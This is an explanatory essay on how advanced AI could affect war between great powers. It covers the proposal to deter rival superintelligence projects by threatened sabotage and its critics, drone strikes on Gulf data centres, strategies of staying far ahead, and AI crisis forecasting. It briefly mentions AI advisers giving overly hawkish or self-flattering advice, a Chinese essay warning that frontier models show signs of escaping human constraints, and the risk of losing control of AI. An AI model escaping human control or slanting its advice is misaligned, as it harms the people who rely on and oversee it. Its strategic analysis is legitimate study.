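- **Bad advice:** AI systems that help leaders make decisions may give them wrong or overly hawkish recommendations.

Several of these could occur together. For example, an AI adviser that overrated its own country's weapons would make war look easier to win and likely to bring smaller losses, which would strengthen the case for a preventive attack.

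The four researchers nonetheless think AI is unlikely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight and crisis procedures reduce the risk further. These restraints have worked between nuclear powers for decades, partly by giving leaders time to think and a strong fear of retaliation. But a monopolist that believed its advantage would disappear within months, and that its AGI could protect it from a counterattack, would have less of both.

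## Threatening sabotage to deter a bid for superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recommend that a government prepared to attack a rival's AI project announce its plans rather than keep them secret, in the hope of never carrying them out. Hendrycks directs the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

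Under MAIM, each great power threatens to sabotage any project that might give a rival sole control of superintelligence. Hendrycks and his colleagues reason that a rival that keeps control of its superintelligence can dominate other countries, and one that loses control puts everyone in danger. Other governments would therefore rather sabotage the project than wait for the result, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to start.

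### From spying to strikes on data centres

The threats escalate in steps. Governments begin by spying on one another's projects. If they see something alarming, they can move on to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the rival a chance to back down.

The paper also proposes that governments tell each other in advance which projects would provoke them. They would build large data centres far from towns, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid defending the data centres so heavily that it alarmed a rival. Eventually they would let each other inspect their AI projects.

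Under MAD, a state retaliates after a nuclear attack, whereas under MAIM it acts before the rival's project succeeds. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They call it preemption, though strictly it is prevention. They also argue that MAIM can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage, since the rival loses its project either way.

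To be deterred, the rival must know about the threat, believe it and expect the sabotage to come in time. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to work on superintelligence, sets out the requirements in more detail. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he lists seven conditions:

- A state cannot reach superintelligence without crossing a red line, meaning a limit that other states have said they will enforce.
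- Other states can detect when it crosses the line.
- They can explain clearly where the line is.
- They are able to carry out their threat.
- They are willing to carry it out.
- The harm they threaten outweighs what the state hopes to gain.
- The state's leaders take costs and benefits into account.

Abecassis considers the lack of a clear red line that others can monitor to be MAIM's main weakness.

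Oscar Delaney of IAPS puts the chance of MAIM happening at about 25%, assuming the United States leads. He reaches this figure by multiplying three estimates. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China expected this, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If China did so, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney treats the desirability of MAIM as a separate question, which depends on how bad a nuclear war would be and whether a slowdown would give researchers time to make superintelligence safe.

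### How often sabotage has to succeed

In a RAND essay of March 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected that giving up an AI project leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. A state might therefore continue its project and risk sabotage.

A simple calculation shows when it would. Suppose superintelligence is worth *V* to a state and the project costs *C*. Sabotage stops the project with probability *q*, and the state then also suffers some further punishment, *P*. Its expected gain from trying is (1 − *q*)*V* − *C* − *qP*, so the threat deters it only if

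*q* > (*V* − *C*)/(*V* + *P*).

With the prize set at 100, sabotage has to be this likely to succeed:

| Cost of the project | Further punishment | Chance of success needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 90% |
| 50 | None | 50% |
| 10 | 100 | 45% |
| 50 | 100 | 25% |

If the prize is large and the threat is only to the project, the sabotage has to be almost certain to work for the threat to deter a state. MIRI reaches a similar conclusion without the algebra. A state that hopes for world dominance will not give up because of a possible delay, so its rivals would have to threaten wider harm, which is more likely to lead to war. The calculation assumes that a state loses nothing by holding back. If the state fears that its rival will build superintelligence instead, the threat has to be stronger still.

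Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that goes ahead. The state must spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and other states can infer its intentions from its refusal to negotiate. In the table, higher costs do make a state easier to deter. But the same spending makes sabotage less likely to succeed, so the net effect could be to make the state easier or harder to deter.

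### Drawing a line and watching it

An AI project has no moment of danger as obvious as a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and his colleagues suggest drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. MIRI objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. The line is also blurred, since AI takes over research gradually and a state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. A model that improves at ordinary programming also improves at AI research, and developers can add to its abilities after training.

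Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can deter without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on American infrastructure. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet rivals seem reluctant to test the threat. IAPS gives a similar example: Russia would probably send aircraft into NATO airspace more boldly if it were certain that nobody would ever shoot at them.

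Vague threats work in these cases partly because everyone would notice a blackout or an intruding jet. But an AI laboratory could have one engineer approve each design its AI systems produced, and then deny that its research was fully autonomous. Outsiders would struggle to disprove this. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which other countries can monitor more easily. This would delay much useful AI along with the dangerous kind.

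Even a clear line would not help a government that could not see its rival cross it. MIRI points out that MAIM's solution is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but a government needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that the two sides would watch each other almost to the point of paranoia, in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". AI Frontiers describes how each government might then want to attack first, because it suspects that fear of a breakthrough will lead the other to attack.

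Hendrycks and Khoja are right that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, but MAIM could still make them worse. A government that had publicly promised to attack would have plans ready and would lose face by waiting, so it might act on a report it would otherwise have checked. Hendrycks and Khoja are more persuasive when they argue that great powers won't open their data centres to inspectors without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage might be one.

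MAIM also works better if laboratories are easy to spy on. IAPS suggests that supporters of MAIM should oppose the highest level of computer security for AI companies, so that rivals can see what they are doing. Such a policy would be hard to get right, because a laboratory would have to be open enough for Chinese intelligence to follow its progress but secure enough to keep its models from terrorists, another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*.

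### Stopping a large AI programme

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats another objection from the 2025 RAND essay, that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks might not work much better. MIRI notes that developers watch a model closely during training and can go back to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis has taken part in tabletop exercises in which the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both projects slowed down, but neither stopped.

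Hendrycks and Khoja think AI is more vulnerable than this suggests. Advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting everything would take a long time and put a developer behind its competitors. IAPS adds that a rival could claim, truthfully or not, to have tampered with a model. An army that believed the claim might not dare to use the model.

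Much of this disagreement is about what sabotage has to achieve. A short delay might be enough for a rival that was close behind, but the rival would have to attack again whenever the gap reopened, and the victim would learn from each attack how to protect itself.

### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

The war in the Gulf provides some evidence of how data centres withstand attack. On March 1, 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Amazon confirmed that drones "directly struck" two in the United Arab Emirates and that another landed near a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit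 three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Iran said it had chosen the targets deliberately.

More than six months after the attack, one site in Abu Dhabi and one in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), a republished Wall Street Journal article. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that some customers lost data permanently. Cloud companies keep copies of data in several buildings within a region, but CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* notes that this can fail if an enemy hits more than one of them.

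The drones may not have caused all of the delay in Bahrain. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that in July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site there with cruise missiles. If the claim is true, a second attack caused part of the long outage.

These attacks support Hendrycks and Khoja's view that data centres are fragile. A few drones put large, expensive buildings out of use for half a year, and a near miss in Bahrain caused damage. But Amazon could tell its customers to move their work to other regions, which supports the critics' point about dispersed targets. The Gulf sites were also within easy reach of Iran, while the largest American data centres are thousands of miles from China. In response to the attacks, the Emirates are considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon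 Middle East data centers*.

The attacks are weaker evidence about escalation. Iran was already at war, whereas under MAIM China would have to decide whether hitting a data centre was worth starting one. The strikes do suggest that victims would see such an attack as more than damage to an AI project. Kahn (2026) reports that the outages disrupted banking and payments. An attacker that intended only to slow a rival's research might also stop people from buying food, which would make a violent response more likely. MAIM's advice to keep AI projects apart from civilian services makes sense for this reason, but commercial data centres often handle both.

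### Whether a government would carry out the threat

A state that threatens sabotage also has to consider how its victim would respond. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of American warning as evidence that vague threats work. But if such a warning works, it also discourages China from the cyberattacks that MAIM relies on.

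China might also have trouble convincing the Americans that it was serious. IAPS observes that it has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. A threat to fire missiles at a data centre is also harder to believe because carrying it out would shock the world.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand what superintelligence could do. They point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. In their view, a bid for total dominance could itself count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. A state can also use the ladder to prove that it is serious, by starting with small attacks and making each one a little worse.

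This reply works best for the lower steps of the ladder. Great powers already spy on one another and break into one another's networks, so a rival would readily believe a threat to do more of this. A threat to fire missiles at American soil is much harder to believe, but only attacks on that scale would be likely to stop a determined project. China could try to escalate slowly from one to the other, but this would give the Americans time to move their computers and prepare to retaliate.

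### A rival that finishes first

A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked might be able to block their sabotage. Mazarr argues that a fast enough developer could in effect nullify its rival's threat. How serious this problem is depends on how long an intelligence recursion would take. Abecassis worries that it could be over before other governments could respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it taking months or years.

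Even several months could leave little time to respond. Suppose a recursion takes six months. If spies need two months to notice it, leaders need one to accept the evidence, and warnings and minor sabotage take another two, only one month is left for stronger measures. If the spies need three months instead of two, no time is left.

IAPS points out that slow AI progress would cause a different problem for MAIM, since the leader might never gain a decisive advantage and nobody would then have a good reason to attack. MAIM therefore suits a world in which progress is fast enough to frighten governments but slow enough for them to react. Mazarr doubts that we live in that world, because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields.

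### When one side thinks the other is far behind

MAIM is especially sensitive to mistakes about who is ahead, because the gap between two countries' AI is the reason for sabotage. If the United States wrongly thought China was years behind, it would watch Chinese laboratories less closely and give fewer warnings. China could notice this and conclude it had a good chance of building superintelligence undisturbed.

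Suppose a Chinese project would cost 10, the prize is worth 100 and the Americans threaten a further punishment of 100. By the formula above, sabotage must have more than a 45% chance of success to deter China. If the Americans have a 90% chance of noticing the project in time and a 60% chance of stopping it once they do, sabotage has a 54% chance of success and China is deterred. If overconfidence cuts their chance of noticing to 50%, the chance of success falls to 30% and China goes ahead. An American government that discovered the project late would also have no time for the lower steps of the ladder, so it would have to choose between accepting Chinese superintelligence and starting with a violent attack.

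The United States might also misjudge how well China could sabotage an American project. Suppose the Americans are racing without threatening anyone, at the same cost and for the same prize, while China threatens only the project. The sabotage would then need a 90% chance of success to deter them. If it would actually have a 95% chance but the Americans put it at 50%, because they think Chinese AI is poor, they will go ahead and China will attack, so deterrence will fail even though the threat was real and strong.

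A country's place in the AI race is a poor predictor of how much it can damage others' AI. Iran has no leading AI company, yet it shut down some of Amazon's data centres for months. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia has little hope of competing.

MAIM also makes underestimating a rival's AI more likely, because the state with the most dangerous project has the best reason to look weak. AI Frontiers warns that advanced AI could make such deception especially effective. Inspections would help, but a state far enough ahead to be worth sabotaging would be the least willing to admit inspectors. A government that underestimates its rival is at least unlikely to bomb a harmless data centre in a panic.

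### Where protecting, threatening and reassuring conflict

Mueller, one of MAIM's earliest critics, considers a wider set of policies in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. A state can discourage attacks on its AI by protecting it, by threatening to retaliate, or by reassuring its rivals and rewarding them for restraint. Most governments would want to do some of each, but each approach can make the others less effective.

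Under MAIM, states would leave their data centres vulnerable so that rivals feel safe, whereas a policy of protection would make them as hard to destroy as possible. Sharing technology may calm a rival, but it also gives the rival better tools for an attack. Threatening retaliation requires forces that can strike quickly and far away, and those forces may frighten a rival that had no plans to attack. Mueller counts attacks on a rival's offensive capabilities as a form of protection, and warns that they could convince the rival that a larger war was coming.

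Retaliation is also a difficult way to deter attacks on AI because a country that is losing the race might gladly accept an exchange in which each side wrecks the other's AI, since the leader would lose more. Mueller compares this to giving up a rook to take a queen. The leader would therefore have to threaten something worse than a response in kind, and its rival might not believe the threat.

Some measures avoid these conflicts. Spare capacity and good repair plans help a state survive an attack without making it better at attacking others. Better ways of tracing cyberattacks make secret sabotage riskier, and Mueller sees no drawback to them. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. Companies may resist paying for spare data centres and stricter security if they don't think an attack is likely.

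### Resilience and restraint

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, consists largely of such measures. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI. Each would improve its intelligence about the other's progress and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, each would prepare its society for the harm AI could do, by strengthening computer security, protecting power and water supplies, and practising how to carry on when systems fail.

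Mazarr argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because both superpowers had a secure second strike, whereas MAIM relies on striking first. He would rather make each country so resilient that an attack on its AI would achieve little and the attacker could expect to suffer for it.

Mazarr's plan, Resilient Equilibrium, relies less on accurate intelligence than MAIM does. Under it, the United States could misjudge China's progress by a few months without missing its only chance to act or bombing anyone by mistake. But the plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually, as Mazarr expects. If one country suddenly pulled far ahead, a promise not to attack would be hard to keep, and spare data centres would not protect the other country from what the leading country did next. A rival can also mistake an effort to avoid falling behind for an effort to win.

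The AGI Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller published at RAND in April 2026, also emphasizes resilience. Its other main element is developing counters to the weapons and methods that a rival's AI makes possible, before the rival is tempted into aggression. The United States would try to keep as many options open as possible, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. This makes the strategy less dependent than MAIM on knowing exactly when a rival will reach superintelligence. It still depends on a fair estimate of the rival's military AI, because a government that underestimates its rival may prepare for the wrong weapons or start too late.

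Resilience does not remove the fear that makes a rival want to attack. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A public promise is the obvious start, but it is subject to the commitment problem, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking the promise. The people in charge might change, or might want different things once they could dominate the world.

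They suggest that the government could make the promise more believable by, for example, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that American AI models must follow, or changing who may authorise the use of force. They think even a combination of such measures might not reassure a rival certain that the United States would soon be able to dominate it.

Real governments are less certain, and that makes reassurance easier. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give anyone such power, a 50% chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and an 80% chance that the Americans would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. China then sees a 20% chance of being destroyed. If it would risk a war only to avoid a danger above 15%, the Americans don't need its complete trust, because reassurances that cut the last figure from 80% to 50% would lower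 the danger to 12.5%. But if the United States pulled so far ahead that China became certain the Americans would gain such power, the danger would rise to 50%, even with the same reassurances.

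## Keeping the peace by staying far ahead

Mazarr and Mueller want to make attacks on AI unrewarding, whoever is ahead. Other writers think it is safest for one country to be far ahead, because a hopelessly outmatched rival has little to gain from a war. A lead that large also lets the country be generous, so these writers think it should offer its rival a share of the benefits of AI in return for restraint.

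Bargaining theory partly supports the case for staying far ahead. If both sides put the leader's chance of winning a war at 99%, there is no mutual optimism, and the weaker side will settle for very little. But this works only if both sides agree about how strong the leader is. It also leaves out how the leader gets so far ahead without a war breaking out first.

### What Aschenbrenner and Amodei propose

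In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner recommends that the United States offer China and other adversaries a deal once it is clearly going to win the race to superintelligence. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept common safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. He expects them to agree because they would know they could not win, and he hopes the offer would dissuade them from a last-ditch attack on Western AI projects.

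He prefers this to a treaty between equals, which he thinks either side could break too easily. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building a few more would have gained little. In AI, a few months of secret work might bring a decisive advantage.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a similar plan in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies, which he called an entente, would secure its supply of chips, expand its AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority while offering the benefits of AI to any country that supported the coalition. As more countries joined, its worst adversaries would become isolated and be better off giving up the contest than fighting a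 stronger enemy. He thought even a temporary advantage might be enough to achieve this.

Amodei's 2026 essays keep the coalition but put more weight on containing adversaries than on what they would get for cooperating. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, surveys the dangers of AI, from bioweapons to lost jobs. One danger is that AI will make dictatorships permanent, which Amodei wants to prevent even where they threaten no other country. He would have democracies use AI to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", but he says they must not use it for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own citizens. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, judged the essay "entirely consistent" with Amodei's earlier work, which is true of the coalition but not of the new emphasis on containment.

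In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described the offer in more detail. Members of the coalition would share chips, defend one another, coordinate their safety rules and spread the economic gains, while each kept full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would begin with democracies and then admit less like-minded countries that met its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. Ideally, the whole world would eventually belong.

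This condition makes the plan less useful for preventing a war. Aschenbrenner would promise the Chinese Communist Party that nobody would interfere with it, while Amodei would ask it to give up tools it may think it needs to stay in power. A Chinese leader who had read both could not tell which offer a victorious United States would make.

Anthropic's official position also has two sides. In a May policy paper quoted by Backer (2026), the company called it "essential" for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments. Three weeks later, it raised the possibility of slowing down. It argued that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads (Quartz, 2026). According to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company thought a meaningful slowdown would need several leading laboratories in several countries to agree.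 In January, Amodei had seen no way to persuade authoritarian governments to stop.

### How big a lead, and for how long?

Aschenbrenner calls two years a healthy lead. He thinks the leader might need to pause for six months to make sure its AI is safe, just when that AI is improving fastest. A country two years ahead would still be 18 months ahead after the pause, but a country two months ahead would fall four months behind, so he expects it would not pause at all. The American lead over China is probably about half a year, and a single six-month pause would use it up.

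Amodei illustrates dominance with an even larger gap, suggesting that a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The present lead is about six months.

Money might widen the US lead. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites an estimate that private investment in AI came to nearly $286 billion in the United States in 2025, against $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding. But Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that only a coalition can match China's scale, because China has enormous factories and a protected home market. A country could therefore lead in AI models and still fall behind in the robots and drones its army would need.

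Even a large lead may not last. Amodei thinks denying chips to authoritarian countries could delay them by a few years at most, after which they would make their own. Theft could erase a lead much faster. Aschenbrenner believes a spy could explain the key ideas behind a leading model in a one-hour call, and that Chinese engineers already have the practical skill to use them. *The Great AI Game*, from oiip, an Austrian foreign policy institute, argues that the race depends on whether companies can protect their best capabilities from cheaper imitation.

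On the other hand, a lead might keep growing, because each generation of AI helps build the next. Amodei fears such a runaway advantage and wants to make sure no dictatorship gets it. When AI progress speeds up, the same six-month lead means a larger gap in ability. A rival could even shorten the lead by a month or two and still fall further behind in ability.

Burdette and Demelash's work suggests that a large but temporary lead may be the most dangerous kind. A leader that expected to be overtaken in three years would have to complete its bargain before then. Its rival would know this and could drag out the talks, and the delay would strengthen the case of any American official who preferred to use force.

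### Would China take the deal?

Aschenbrenner assumes that China will see that it has lost. But Chinese officials who knew only about the American models on sale might think the race was closer than it was, and reject an offer they would otherwise have accepted.

Suppose China does see the lead growing. It can resist now, by racing harder or by sabotage, or wait for the American offer. Let everything at stake be worth 1 to China, and suppose resisting now is worth 0.3. The Americans will eventually offer a share worth 0.5, but by then they will be strong enough to take it back, leaving China with nothing. If China sees a 50% chance that they will keep their word, the deal is worth only 0.25, so China resists. It waits only if it puts that chance above 60% or, with the chance still at 50%, expects an offer of more than 0.6.

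Once the United States has a decisive lead, resisting may be worth only 0.05 to China, which would then accept almost any deal. Aschenbrenner wants to make the deal at that point, but China has to decide whether to resist much earlier. He recognises this danger and expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous" at first. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without a Chinese attack, and could then either intimidate the Chinese government or overthrow it with acceptable losses.

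In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed the Baruch Plan. An international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work, and the Americans would give up their bombs once inspections and controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. It was already working on its own bomb and expected to catch up, so it had little reason to accept a deal that depended on American goodwill.

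Aschenbrenner's precedent is the later nuclear bargain, in which countries renounced the bomb in return for help with nuclear energy. That bargain limited the spread of nuclear weapons, but mostly among weaker states and American allies. The Soviet Union and China built arsenals and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as recognised nuclear powers. Their conduct is a better guide to how a great-power rival might behave.

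Promises to share technology have also met disbelief. When President Reagan offered at Reykjavik in 1986 to share his planned missile defence with the Soviet Union, Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously because the United States would not even share milking machines. Chinese officials could respond similarly if the United States promised to share superintelligence while restricting China's access to chips.

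The leading country might gain more trust by sharing before it had won. In *Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power*, Naci Cankaya and Jakub Krys reply to Aschenbrenner that countries should share the benefits of the most capable AI and even some of the power over it. A rival with real control over part of the system would not have to rely on the leader's promise. But it could also more easily copy the technology and end the lead, so someone who thinks a lead is essential would hesitate to share control.

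### One lead for attack and defence

A missile shield that could protect American cities from an unprovoked attack could also protect them from Chinese retaliation after an American first strike. When Reagan announced his missile defence plan in 1983, he acknowledged that other countries could see such defences as aggressive if the United States combined them with offensive weapons. Soviet planners had to prepare for both possibilities because the same hardware would have served either purpose.

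AI makes the ambiguity worse. Amodei describes powerful AI as a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, which could assign ten million each to military strategy, weapons research and general science. Its owner could reassign them all in an afternoon without any change visible by satellite.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military systems are so similar that inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel with common standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that would make military AI recognisable. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to lucrative markets. These standards could help a leading state show restraint from day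 to day, but they would give rivals less reassurance that it would not one day use its civilian models for war.

Aschenbrenner's own account gives a rival reason to worry, because he expects that the drones and sensors that would make the United States too strong to challenge could also destroy a nuclear arsenal. Even if they could not, the two sides might disagree about whether they could, and Amodei acknowledges that such a disagreement could be destabilising. If American leaders believed they were protected from China's missiles and Chinese leaders believed otherwise, both might refuse to back down in a crisis.

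### American policy in 2026

The American government's language fits the plan. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as insisting that "we are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". The title of his government's 2025 AI strategy begins *Winning the Race*.

In December 2025 it also launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve ‘Pax Silica’ Through AI* lists the first partners as Israel, Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom. This looks like part of Amodei's entente, but members do not have to be democracies. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026.

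Washington has been less consistent about chips. It has repeatedly loosened export controls, and in December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Amodei compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that an American company made the casings. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts have held up better on computing and energy than on politics, and that looser export controls are one way events have diverged from them.

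The government then also tightened its controls by restricting the foreign computing power that Chinese laboratories rent. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Unnamed sources cited in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

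The rule could lengthen the American lead, but it could also make the lead harder to measure. If a Chinese company publishes a model only once a year, American testers may spend months judging the company by an old model and underestimate what it has in its laboratory. The rule also gives Chinese leaders evidence that the United States means to hold their country back, which makes an American promise to share the benefits less believable.

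### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Chinese officials have begun to write about AGI as a danger. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026). In the same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

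These statements could mean that China will avoid a race or that it will join one. A party that fears losing control of AI has a reason to hold back and welcome an agreement. But, as Aschenbrenner argues, a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also realise what it could lose by coming second. The *Qiushi* essay suggests that some people close to the leadership believe in an intelligence explosion, but it is weaker evidence that China will stay out of a race to start one.

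China's published plans are mostly about using AI. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set targets for spreading AI through the economy, including a usage rate above 70% by 2027 for AI agents and smart devices, but no date for AGI. Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek has described AGI as its goal since it began, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate aim.

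Chinese scholars have also followed the American debate about slowing down AI development. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that the pause Anthropic described would need both the United States and China to take part. It also treats the company's emphasis on safety as a narrative built up over time, so the proposal may seem less sincere to Chinese readers than to American ones. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees little sign of an arms control agreement between the two governments.

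The public evidence suggests that China is not running a crash programme for AGI but could start one quickly, because its companies already want to build it. American policy could determine whether it does. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The Hopium Wars* that if the West pursues Amodei's entente, China will almost certainly race too. He calls this a "suicide race" because both countries would suffer enormously if either built AGI before anyone knew how to control it. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes the related criticism that describing AI as a national struggle for survival helps to create that struggle.

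### Overselling AGI

To persuade a rival to give up, the leading state has to convince it that AGI will be decisive. Karl Mueller advises against exaggerating how decisive it will be. According to the summary of his argument in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, a state that fears a disarming strike may launch a preventive attack even if such a strike is technically infeasible. If Fearon is right about the limits of AGI, exaggeration would be especially foolish, because the United States would frighten China with a power that the United States was never going to have.

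Aschenbrenner could reply that modesty is also risky, because a rival that underestimates the leader may challenge it. A government could reduce both risks by demonstrating specific abilities, such as repairing its networks quickly or keeping its forces working under attack, without claiming that AGI will make nuclear weapons obsolete. But it would have trouble getting everyone to keep to this message. Amodei writes publicly that powerful AI might find submarines or interfere with nuclear command. He means to warn American readers about a Chinese lead, but Chinese officials can read the passage as a reason to fear an American one.

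### The power of the winner

Keeping the peace through dominance also requires trusting whoever dominates. Current Affairs attacks Amodei for describing the terrible power of AI and then working to give that power to the American military. It calls his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic".

Amodei has partly answered this. He wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, and wants such weapons everywhere to respond to courts and lawmakers as well as commanders. A coalition would also spread power among several states. Its members would have some leverage over Washington, because the most advanced chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. That leverage would shrink if the United States learned to make the machines and chips itself, which superintelligence might help it do.

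Defenders of the plan answer that a Chinese lead would be worse. Aschenbrenner admits he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, but he points to its treatment of the Uyghurs and Hong Kong. He fears that a dictator with obedient robot soldiers would never have to worry about a coup or an uprising. This is a serious argument, and many people who dislike American dominance would still prefer it to such a dictatorship.

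The answer assumes that one country has to dominate. Neither may be able to if nuclear deterrence survives AGI or if both countries adopt AGI at about the same time. Amodei replies that even a balance of power could leave people in autocracies under permanent repression. But an American lead would help them only if the United States used it to interfere in those countries, and Aschenbrenner's bargain depends on a promise not to interfere.

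It also assumes that Americans would keep control of their AI, and that China would seek dominance even if the United States slowed down. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the choice depended on how likely China was to build superintelligence if the United States stopped. But racing might only reduce that danger. Suppose that Chinese domination would be as bad as a great war or losing control of AI. If the chance of Chinese domination is 20% when the Americans hold back and 5% when they race, racing is justified if it adds no more than 15 percentage points to the risk of war and loss of control. If China is not really seeking dominance, and the chance is only 6% when the Americans hold back, racing is justified only if it adds no more than one point.

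## Using AI to forecast, verify and manage crises

AI might also make war less likely between powers that are roughly equal. Governments could use it to predict how a crisis will develop, get advice during it, and check whether a rival is keeping an agreement. In each case, leaders would have to decide how far to trust a system they could not fully test beforehand.

### Forecasting a crisis

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps makes the most ambitious proposal, which is for rival governments to run crisis simulations that they can compare with one another. A government considering a blockade would enter its plan and get estimates of the economic damage, the political effects at home and the chance that the fighting would spread. It would also learn how the other side was likely to interpret the move.

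Kreps expects governments and companies to build their own systems rather than share one run by the United Nations. They would agree only on common methods, such as which assumptions to enter and how to stress-test the results, so nobody would have to hand over a secret model. Kreps thinks AI's tendency to make things more uniform, which people often complain about in writing and art, would be an advantage here because governments with similar forecasts are less likely to misread each other.

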